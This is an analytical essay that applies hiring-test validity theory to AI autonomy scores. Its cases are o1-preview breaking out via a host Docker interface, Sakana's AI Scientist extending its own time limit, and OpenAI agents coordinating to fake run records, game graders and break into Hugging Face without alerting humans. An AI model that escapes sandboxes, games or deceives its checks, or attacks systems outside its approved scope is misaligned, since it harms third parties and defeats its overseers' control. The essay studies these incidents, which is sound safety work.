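# Unintended agent behaviour in AI evaluations as early evidence on dangerous autonomy

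## What it takes to check a measure of AI autonomy

An autonomy measure is a test score meant to show how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do without human help. Developers and outside testers use such scores partly because a system that can carry out long pieces of work alone might also do serious damage alone, and a rising score could warn them before that happens. The warning is reliable only if the scores predict dangerous autonomous action. Testing this would ordinarily mean collecting cases of such action and comparing them with earlier scores, but there is no AI case that people agree is a full example.

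People disagree about how close the recorded events come to loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review from February 2026, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause loss-of-control scenarios and that there was too little evidence to tell when they would, as Computer Weekly reported. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Afterwards, the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events" as already happening, in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as loss of control. The safety report used the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A United Nations scientific panel asks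 only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, according to Hindustan Times. The Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted two and a half days, arguably fits the panel's description but not the safety report's.

### Agents and the tests they take

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. A layer of software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, such as a terminal command, the scaffold executes it, and the model receives the output and proposes the next action. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (NPR, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to complete tasks over an extended period without supervision. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit testing organisation METR, said in Senate testimony that agents can now finish tasks that would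 take human experts days, and that they work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems. The standard test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine with a known weakness, and the agent passes if it submits that text. Scoring is automatic and simple because the checker only compares two strings, but this also means that any route to the flag earns the same mark. One agent, for example, got the flag by exploiting a misconfigured host when its hacking challenge turned out to be broken. Passing by a route the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

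The time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually by paying professionals to attempt them. It then runs an agent on each task six times independently and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

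A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can run alone, a misreading that METR explicitly corrects. The horizon is also not a sharp cut-off between success and failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) adds that people can't delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours, the range the most capable models have reached, are unreliable with its present tasks.

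### Criterion and validity

Psychologists who build hiring tests have done this kind of checking for decades, and the terms used here are theirs. The criterion is the real outcome that a measure should predict, such as job performance for a hiring test, and researchers check the measure against it. Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts a later criterion, and Schmidt (1998) ranked it as the most important practical property of a personnel assessment method. Concurrent validity is how well a measure agrees with a criterion taken at about the same time, as when a firm tests its present staff and compares the scores with their current job ratings. Concurrent validity is quicker to establish, but it is weaker support for a warning, because a warning has to come before the event.

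The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) works through an invented example with 400 people:

| Test score | People | Unacceptable on the job | Adequate or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Middle | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| High | 100 | 2 | 98 |

Of the 100 low scorers, 47 fail at the job, while almost none of the high scorers do. With performance graded on four levels instead of two, the correlation between test score and job performance is .40, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would be an ordinary result for a real hiring test. Such a test is useful to an employer with many posts to fill, but its predictions would be wrong for many individuals, since the other 53 low scorers would have done the work adequately.

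Without its two right-hand columns, the table is only a list of scores, and no statistical method can calculate the measure's validity from scores alone. AI autonomy is in roughly that position. Filling in the outcome column by marking every model so far as "no catastrophe" doesn't help, because a correlation divides by the spread of both variables. A column of identical entries has no spread, so the correlation is undefined whatever the scores are.

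A hiring test also predicts the performance of the same person who took it, whereas a warning about AI mostly concerns models that do not exist yet. A forecast based on today's models therefore has to hold for their successors.

### When the real outcome is out of reach

During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces selected men to train as pilots, navigators and bombardiers. The outcome that mattered, performance in combat, certainly existed, but they could hardly measure it. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) sorted the available criteria by their distance from that outcome.

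The ultimate criterion is the final goal itself, such as a bombardier dropping every bomb on the target with maximum precision in combat. An immediate criterion is the earliest available result, such as whether a trainee pilot graduates from primary training. Intermediate criteria lie between the two and include later stages of training, gunnery scores and the ratings of superior officers. Thorndike classed even a rating from the theatre of operations as intermediate, because the air force cared about how a man performed and only incidentally about what his superior thought of it.

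Combat records came late in the war and were incomplete and inconsistently formatted, so the psychologists checked most of their tests against training results instead. Agreement between two training results lent some support to each, but nobody had correlated either with performance in combat. Thorndike warned that a vocabulary test might predict gunnery school grades well and yet be entirely useless for picking good combat gunners.

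He also held that the choice of an ultimate criterion always rests on rational grounds, because there is nothing further to test it against. This problem largely remained in peacetime. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, observed that researchers can check a test against a criterion but generally have no empirical standard for checking the criterion itself. Somebody therefore has to choose the criterion for AI autonomy. A workable choice is that an AI agent acts on its own, against its operators' intent, and does grave and lasting harm. Each occurrence would be a criterion event.

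Any substitute for the ultimate criterion can have three faults. One is deficiency, which means that the substitute leaves out an important part of the outcome. For example, an intrusion that ends within days and does no lasting harm lacks what would make it a catastrophe.

A criterion is contaminated when something extraneous influences it, which can include the measure being checked. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top test score and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions. Similarly, if testers give high-scoring models harder tasks, more tools and longer runs, those models get more chances to misbehave, and scores and incidents will rise together even if autonomy has no bearing on danger.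 The National Research Council considers contamination most serious when, as here, the extraneous factor correlates with the predictor.

A criterion can be precise and fair but still irrelevant, meaning that it has little to do with the goal, as in the gunnery-school example. Agents that habitually capture flags by unintended routes might do so only in evaluations.

Collecting more data would not fix any of these problems. Thorndike noted that a larger sample can make up for random error in a criterion, which only weakens the relationships a researcher finds. But systematic irrelevant variation can produce a stable, convincing relationship with the wrong thing, and a longer list of incidents would only make that relationship look firmer.

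### Incidents as stand-ins

"Proto-criterion event" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for a lesser incident that someone proposes as a stand-in for a criterion event. In Thorndike's scheme it would be a candidate for an intermediate criterion. Others have expressed the same idea in looser terms. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), the UN panel treated the Hugging Face attack as an early warning of loss of human control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, used the phrase "warning shots". The strongest statement came from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the attack. She wrote, in a remark quoted by NPR, that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. This is an expert's impression, and nobody has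 measured that distance, but it makes clear that a proto-criterion event would have to be an earlier point on the path to the criterion event.

An incident is an episode in which an agent did something that its testers or operators did not intend and had not set out to provoke. The last condition rules out a great deal of research. ImpossibleBench, one of the test sets that Bouke reviews, consists of coding tasks whose automatic tests contradict their written specification, so any pass is a shortcut. An agent that passes has engaged in reward hacking, but this is not an incident, because the tasks were designed to see which agents would take the shortcut. Such experiments have a known denominator, the number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred and been noticed. Incidents usually lack this denominator, but they have the advantage that nobody arranged them.

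Bouke found 22 incident reports and 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The count of incidents depends on what qualifies as one. Bouke required a primary source and an effect, achieved or attempted, outside the scope that the operator had approved. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, ranging from sandbox escapes to made-up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a total counts every case equally, regardless of severity.

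Incidents can't always be separated clearly from experiments. An agent in a hacking test is instructed to hack, so the only unintended part may be its choice of target. The same run can then yield both a score and an incident. Thorndike encountered a similar problem and remarked that, with two imperfect measures, it is not always clear which is the standard and which is being tested.

### Two links

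Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that an intermediate criterion can serve as the predictor for a later stage. For AI agents, incidents are the intermediate criterion, so autonomy scores must predict incidents and incidents must predict catastrophe.

Whether agents with higher autonomy scores are involved in more incidents can be tested with data, but there are reasons to doubt that the link is strong. An autonomy score measures capability, which is what an agent can do. An incident also requires an opportunity and propensity, which is what the agent tends to do when it has that opportunity. Bouke writes the probability that an agent escapes its approved scope at a given attempt as e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. A longer time horizon could go with a higher a, a lower a or no change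 in a, and b depends heavily on how well somebody configured the sandbox.

Results from related tests are mixed on whether propensity rises with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, found that a composite of general-knowledge scores tracked task success but did not consistently track safety. This is a hint at most, because general knowledge isn't autonomy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well while taking harmful steps that a check of the final result doesn't detect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. If the benchmarks in use don't test those abilities, evaluators have to use a general score as a proxy.

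There is no data on the catastrophes themselves, so linking incidents to them depends on judgement. Thorndike fell back on the same kind of judgement for relevance, which rests on how well the analyst knows both the substitute measure and the final goal, and on "the basic sagacity of the analyst". An analyst can check whether an incident contained steps that a catastrophe would need, such as getting out of isolation, hiding from monitors or holding on to access, but can't count how often those steps led to the rest.

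Both links must be strong, because two positive correlations do not guarantee that scores correlate positively with catastrophe. If scores correlate with incidents at r and incidents with catastrophe at s, the correlation of scores with catastrophe can lie anywhere between rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). Even two correlations of .60, which is high for psychology, allow anything from −.28 to 1. The range is entirely positive only when r² + s² exceeds 1. If the first correlation is .40, as in the hiring example, the second must be above about .92 to guarantee that higher scores go with more danger. If it is lower, we also need a reason to think that whatever makes high-scoring agents have incidents would also make them dangerous.

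There are roughly three views on whether the known incidents can serve this purpose. Some people treat them as early outcome data, because agents did go beyond their limits and in some cases reached systems that belonged to others. Others object that the record is too selective, since it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish. A third group thinks the incidents are too artificial, because they resulted from broken tasks, leaky sandboxes and pressure to score well, conditions that would not carry over to the world outside the test.

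## The two early cases: a broken hacking challenge and an edited time limit

Two episodes from 2024 are useful for comparing these views because both were small and the developers described them in some detail. In one, an OpenAI model got the flag in a hacking challenge that had failed to start. In the other, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI edited a time limit on its own experiments and, in a separate run, wrote a script that kept restarting itself. Both episodes can be read as dramatic or as dull, and the published details don't always show which reading is right.

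### The challenge that failed to start

In September 2024, OpenAI published a system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering (OpenAI, 2024). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. The episode involved a "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the launched version.

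The challenge was to break into software running in a container on a remote machine. A container is a packaged environment that keeps a program separate from the rest of the computer, and the computer that runs it is called the host. A bug in OpenAI's testing system prevented the container from starting, so the agent had nothing to break into and no permitted way to pass.

When the agent could not connect, it guessed that the network was failing to look up the machine's name and scanned the network for the missing container. It found the control interface of Docker, the program that starts and stops containers on the host. A misconfiguration had left this interface open. The agent used it to list the containers, picked out the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it had failed. It couldn't repair the container, so it launched a new copy with the start-up instruction changed to print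 the flag into a log, then read the log through the same interface.

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects from its models. In the same sentence, it wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power or access, because these help with almost any goal. On OpenAI's account, the agent found that its goal was impossible, gained access to the host as an additional resource, and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

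These descriptions are compatible because one is about purpose and effect and the other is about the pattern of behaviour. A technician who restarts a server that is down from the administrator's console follows the same pattern, and this worries nobody. The episode would be more alarming if the agent had known that the host was off limits, but OpenAI reported no instruction saying so. Since the agent's task was to hack, only its choice of target was unintended.

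It is also unclear how much protection the agent got past. OpenAI wrote that it did not rely for security on the separation between container and host or on the virtual machine around them, and that its infrastructure "remained secure". If so, the agent got past only an inner layer and never tested the protections OpenAI did rely on. OpenAI is the only source for this, and it did not describe those protections.

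### What the same model scored

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, OpenAI rates models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories. It rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, before and after safety training.

The cybersecurity rating was based on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions. The agent had 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. OpenAI (2024) published new figures for o1-preview, using an updated method, in the December 2024 system card for the full o1 model.

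| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final, September | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final, September | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, updated method, December | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, updated method, December | 46% | 13% | 13% |

In September, the pre-mitigation version that took the flag from the log scored about the same as the final version. Between September and December, o1-preview went from solving none of the collegiate tasks to solving a quarter, and the only reason OpenAI gave for the differences was the updated method. A score that changes this much with the testing procedure is a weak basis for correlations.

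Oddly, both models did better on professional tasks than on collegiate ones in the September figures. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, the designers of one challenge expected contestants to need an advanced Python technique, but a simple one they hadn't considered was enough.

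That would not count as an incident, because the agent attacked the right target and only found an easier way in. But it makes the word "unintended" harder to use, because much of the professional score apparently came from unintended solutions. If an analyst counted every unforeseen shortcut as an incident, scores and incidents would rise together simply because the same runs produced both, which would be a direct form of criterion contamination. To avoid this, the analyst has to separate unexpected ways of attacking the assigned target from attacks on something else, and only the container episode clearly belongs in the second group.

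Each version of the model made over 1,200 attempts, 12 at each of more than a hundred tasks. OpenAI wrote that better reasoning had led to more reward hacking, including cases where the model found an easier route through a task that was loosely specified or that a bug had made impossible. It gave no count and described only the container episode, as a "noteworthy example". The 1,200 attempts are the wrong denominator for that episode, because the agent could take this route only when the target was down and the host's control interface was open. The published details are consistent with very different propensities to take it. If the bug affected all 12 attempts at the challenge and the agent went through the host once, the rate was one in 12. If the bug occurred only once, the agent took the only opportunity it had.

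The tests behind the autonomy rating included interview questions for research engineers, real software repairs, and longer tasks in which the agent had to acquire or set up computing resources. OpenAI chose the longer tasks because a model would need these abilities to copy itself and keep running without human help. In one of them, the agent had to load a language model into a Docker container, so the testers deliberately connected it to Docker's control interface. Starting a container was one of the easier subtasks that OpenAI scored separately.

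Starting a container through Docker earned credit in the autonomy test, but nearly the same act was an incident in the hacking test. The main difference was that testers had granted the access in the autonomy test and left it open by mistake in the hacking test. This supports the idea that autonomy tests measure skills that matter for incidents. However, the skill alone is weak evidence of danger, since the agent was doing ordinary technical work in both tests.

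The models did well on many of the subtasks but failed all the main tasks. The automatic checker passed some of their attempts, but OpenAI's staff read those runs and found that the models had silently left major parts undone, in several cases by substituting an easier language model for the one the task specified. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes.

METR also tested the models before release. According to OpenAI, METR found that the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback with basic scaffolds, and that even with better scaffolds they did no better than the best public model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR believed its results underestimated the models' abilities, and it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on those abilities, partly because a little work on the scaffold had raised the results substantially.

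When a model rated Low on autonomy is involved in an incident, the rating may not reflect a real danger, the incident may not have been dangerous, or the tests may have underrated the model. As with the hiring test, a useful measure can be wrong about individuals, so one surprising case is weak evidence about an autonomy measure without the outcomes for many other models.

In the December card, OpenAI wrote that it had not observed in o1 the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen in o1-preview. The two models had fairly similar scores, so this might suggest that propensity can change while capability stays roughly level. But OpenAI did not say whether it had since repaired the broken challenge and closed the open interface, which would have denied o1 the same opportunity.

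### The time limit and the self-restarting script

Sakana AI's case came a month earlier, in August 2024. The company and its academic partners had built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, for about $15 per paper. The unintended behaviour appeared while they were using the system, not during a test of dangerous abilities.

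The system starts from a template, a working experiment written by a person. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template to test a new idea, then the system runs the edited code and uses the result to choose the next step. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, says that Aider edits a file called experiment.py in up to five rounds. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a run fails, the system sends Aider the failing code and the error message and asks for a patch, and that each experiment has a time limit of two hours (7,200 seconds).

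The original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports three unwanted behaviours under the heading of safe code execution. In one run, the agent wrote code into the experiment file that relaunched the experiment, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its results at every update step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The researchers acknowledged that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing".

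In its announcement, under the title "The AI Scientist Bloopers", Sakana AI wrote that the system occasionally tried to increase its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script". The company published screenshots of the code changes and recommended sandboxing as a remedy. The phrase "its own execution script" suggests that the agent had tampered with the program that controlled it.

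A pseudonymous critic who went through the released code came to a different conclusion. The agent's job is to edit an experiment file. A harness that the agent can't edit, and perhaps can't see, runs that file and, in the released version, enforces the time limit. But the timing code in Sakana's screenshot of the edit looks like the code in the experiment templates and nothing like the code in the harness. The critic inferred that an earlier version of the system had kept a time limit inside the experiment file, and that the agent changed that limit. If so, the agent changed one line in a file it was supposed to edit.

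The critic also found no mention of the time limit in the released prompts, let alone an instruction not to change it. The screenshot shows the agent responding to a notice that its run had timed out after 7,200 seconds by proposing to increase the limit or add some way of handling timeouts. This is an obvious, if lazy, answer for a coding assistant that has just received an error and a request to fix it.

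The self-restarting script has an even more mundane explanation. The agent's prompt included the statement that "we will run" a certain command after each change, followed by an instruction in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. This was meant to ensure that the edited code worked with the command, but the critic thought the agent had misread it as a demand to put the command into the code. The agent's note that the next experiment would now start automatically fits that reading. The critic regarded the terabyte of saved copies as waste. The agent gained nothing from the storage, so it is a poor example of an agent seeking resources.

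The critic acknowledged a gap in this argument. The screenshots match none of the logs that Sakana released and seem to come from an older version of the system, which might have included an instruction not to change the time limit. The gap weakens Sakana's account at least as much, because outsiders can't check that account either. The critic asked for clarification on the project's public code page, and Sakana does not appear to have answered publicly.

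The independent assessment gives the critic some indirect support. In one experiment the agent meant to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout, which made the results worthless, and its experiments for several other ideas failed to run. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* concludes that the system cannot critically assess its own results. An agent that makes such mistakes could easily misread a confusing prompt. However, it made these mistakes on different tasks, and they don't rule out a tendency to get around limits.

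The system's creators later published a study of it in *Nature* in March 2026, according to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026). In what appears to be the openly posted text of that study, Yamada and colleagues call for more research to keep open-ended exploratory AI safe, but the main text does not mention the edited time limit or the self-restarting script.

The story reappears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. In it, the system's creators say that the agent ran its code in a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget and sometimes tried "sneaky ways" to run it for longer. In the example shown, the agent changed the limit from two hours to four. Two of the collection's authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also worked on the AI Scientist. The collection's authors set out to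 verify the historical accuracy of their anecdotes, but this account does not address whether the limit was in a file that the agent had permission to edit.

The later retelling's "controlled sandbox" is hard to reconcile with the minimal sandboxing described in the original paper. The original description is probably more accurate. It dates from the time of the events, and it reports a weakness in the researchers' own setup, which they had little reason to invent. It also fits what happened, since a well-controlled sandbox would normally cap the number of processes before a person had to intervene. The retelling makes the episode look more like an escape than the 2024 record does.

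### Four questions for reading an incident

Much of the disagreement over both cases comes from treating four questions as one: whether there was a boundary, whether anyone had told the agent about it, whether the agent crossed it, and whether anything outside the test changed as a result. For the AI Scientist, "the test" means the experiment that the agent was running.

| Question | o1-preview and the flag | The edited time limit | The self-restarting script |
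|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a boundary? | Yes, but a misconfiguration had left it open | Yes, a time limit, though its location is disputed | No clear one, with minimal sandboxing |
| Was the agent told of it? | No instruction reported | Not in the released prompts; the older version is unknown | No, and the prompt was ambiguous |
| Did it cross it? | Yes, it used the host instead of the assigned target | It tried to move the limit; whether this broke a rule is disputed | There was no clear boundary to cross |
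| Did anything outside the test change? | A new container on the test host, and nothing reported beyond it | Nothing reported | Processes multiplied until a person intervened |

The o1-preview case is the stronger candidate for a proto-criterion event. The agent left its assigned target, found an unguarded route to a more powerful position and used it, and an agent that did grave harm might well need to do the same. As far as OpenAI reported, o1-preview did not hide anything, keep its access afterwards or go beyond the test system. The edited time limit is much weaker evidence, since the agent may have been allowed to make that edit.

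The last row of the table almost reverses this ranking. The self-restarting script caused the most practical trouble of the three incidents, but it also looks the most like a simple misunderstanding and the least like a loss of control. Practical harm is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent was trying to get past its limits.

The answers in the second row make all three episodes weak evidence of propensity. Breaking a limit shows something about how an agent treats its operators' wishes if the agent knows about the limit. Otherwise, it mainly shows what the agent can do and what its operators forgot to block.

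A defender of the dramatic reading can reply that operators will never state every limit. OpenAI could hardly have warned its agent away from an interface it didn't know was open. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from nuclear fusion. Researchers had trained an AI controller to hold plasma steady inside a reactor, and it succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No engineer would have done this, and nobody had thought to forbid it. The physicists were impressed, but they asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor.

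## The 2026 cases in which agents reached real systems

None of the 2024 episodes affected anyone else's computers, and as far as the developers reported, nobody had told the agents about the limits they got around. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, differed in both respects. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems that Hugging Face's users rely on, although the test instructions allowed the agents to attack only one assigned program in one specified way.

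Two detailed accounts came out in August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, the damage and its own response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and the reasons they gave. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI.

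### The message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to turn that vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a flag. From the evening of 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or to other agents.

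But the sandboxes all fetched software packages from the same server inside OpenAI, which did not keep its users apart. Agents with impossible tasks tended to search the server for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had given up on solving its task as intended left a request for ideas where the others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote on finding it. OpenAI's agents had improvised similar boards during training since May. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this one, according to METR, and had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

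Within an hour of the first message, one of the agents suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. However, the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would review the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the assigned vulnerability. METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, the agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and attacked another company in the process.

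One agent did much of the organising. It had the same impossible task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. It sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Its main projects were to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter the records of runs and interfere with the grading. Agents often split their assignments and passed parts on to others. They also developed conventions for asking one another to wait or for vetoing a plan, and at least 19 of them set up digital signatures to prove who had sent a message.

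Some of these projects required agents to give up their own chance of passing. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and urge them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the others information about the scorer. This doesn't fit the simplest picture of reward hacking, in which each agent tries only to pass its own task. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a calculated flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely asked for anything in return. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to collaborate with other agents, which could explain some of this.

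METR judged that the group probably achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, though it also wasted a lot of effort. Agents built easier versions of many targets but never got the test to use any of them. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart, and they were wrong. By 13 July they still had no general way past the scorer.

### The intrusion

The attack began with agents looking on Hugging Face for records of other runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in. By about 16:00 UTC that day, an agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.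 OpenAI estimates that less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of Hugging Face's machines.

About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, partly because it had not seen them discussing a point at which many budgets would run out together. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it presumably didn't stop them on purpose. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

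According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users and took full control of at least one production machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a hacking benchmark. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached the product.

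The agents also used systems belonging to other outside parties along the way. They took over a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files in someone's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's list of the damage includes no destroyed data or interruption to Hugging Face's service. The break-in was serious, but it did not cause the grave and lasting harm required for a criterion event.

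Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to odd activity on its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had reused keys and code left by earlier agents.

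While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the breach. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents were probably the attackers.

### What the agents were after

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR based its conclusion on the agents' reasoning, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. It had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

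| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system labelled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the record of another attempt to learn about the scoring. METR's reading still seems more likely, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution and could already calculate the flags, so an answer key would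 have added little.

The difference affects what the attack is evidence of. Learning to deceive the scorer is closer to defeating oversight than stealing an answer is, because it lets an agent pass whatever it does instead of just once. The agents did not learn to do this. OpenAI wrote that the group had "successfully completed its objectives", which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that it never discovered a general way past the scorer.

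The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended, and that none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope but carried on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

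A few agents held back. One judged that another's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. One kept using its stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board whether it could use email credentials it had found on a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset. A different agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials and first got data out of the company's servers.

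METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. No agent alerted a human. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered doing so, and some of them saw no way to do it or thought it wasn't their job.

Agents put much more work into deceiving software than into hiding from people, which they hardly ever wrote about. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained faked entries, all apparently small tests of ways to fool the scorer the agents imagined. Agents also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, and a few gave harmful changes bland labels to make them look innocent. METR can't rule out more serious cases, because successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

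About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The internal model is comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release it. The Sol agents also took serious steps. OpenAI reports that one ran code on a Hugging Face server and that others read private data.

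This split does not show how much more likely agents running the internal model were to attack, because neither account gives the number of agents launched with each model. The models can be partly compared among agents that had used the board. OpenAI found 1,196 transcripts by searching for traces of the board, and 122 of them, about 10%, came from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the attackers, Sol agents on the board were perhaps half as likely to join the attack as those running the internal model. Both shares are rough, so this is only weak evidence.

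### Limits of the investigation

METR's investigation is the best evidence on the agents' behaviour in any of these cases, but it was quick, taking six days over three visits, and it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to miss agents that stayed out of it. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied everything that matched a simple search for use of the board. To check this larger set, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the runs that had produced them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

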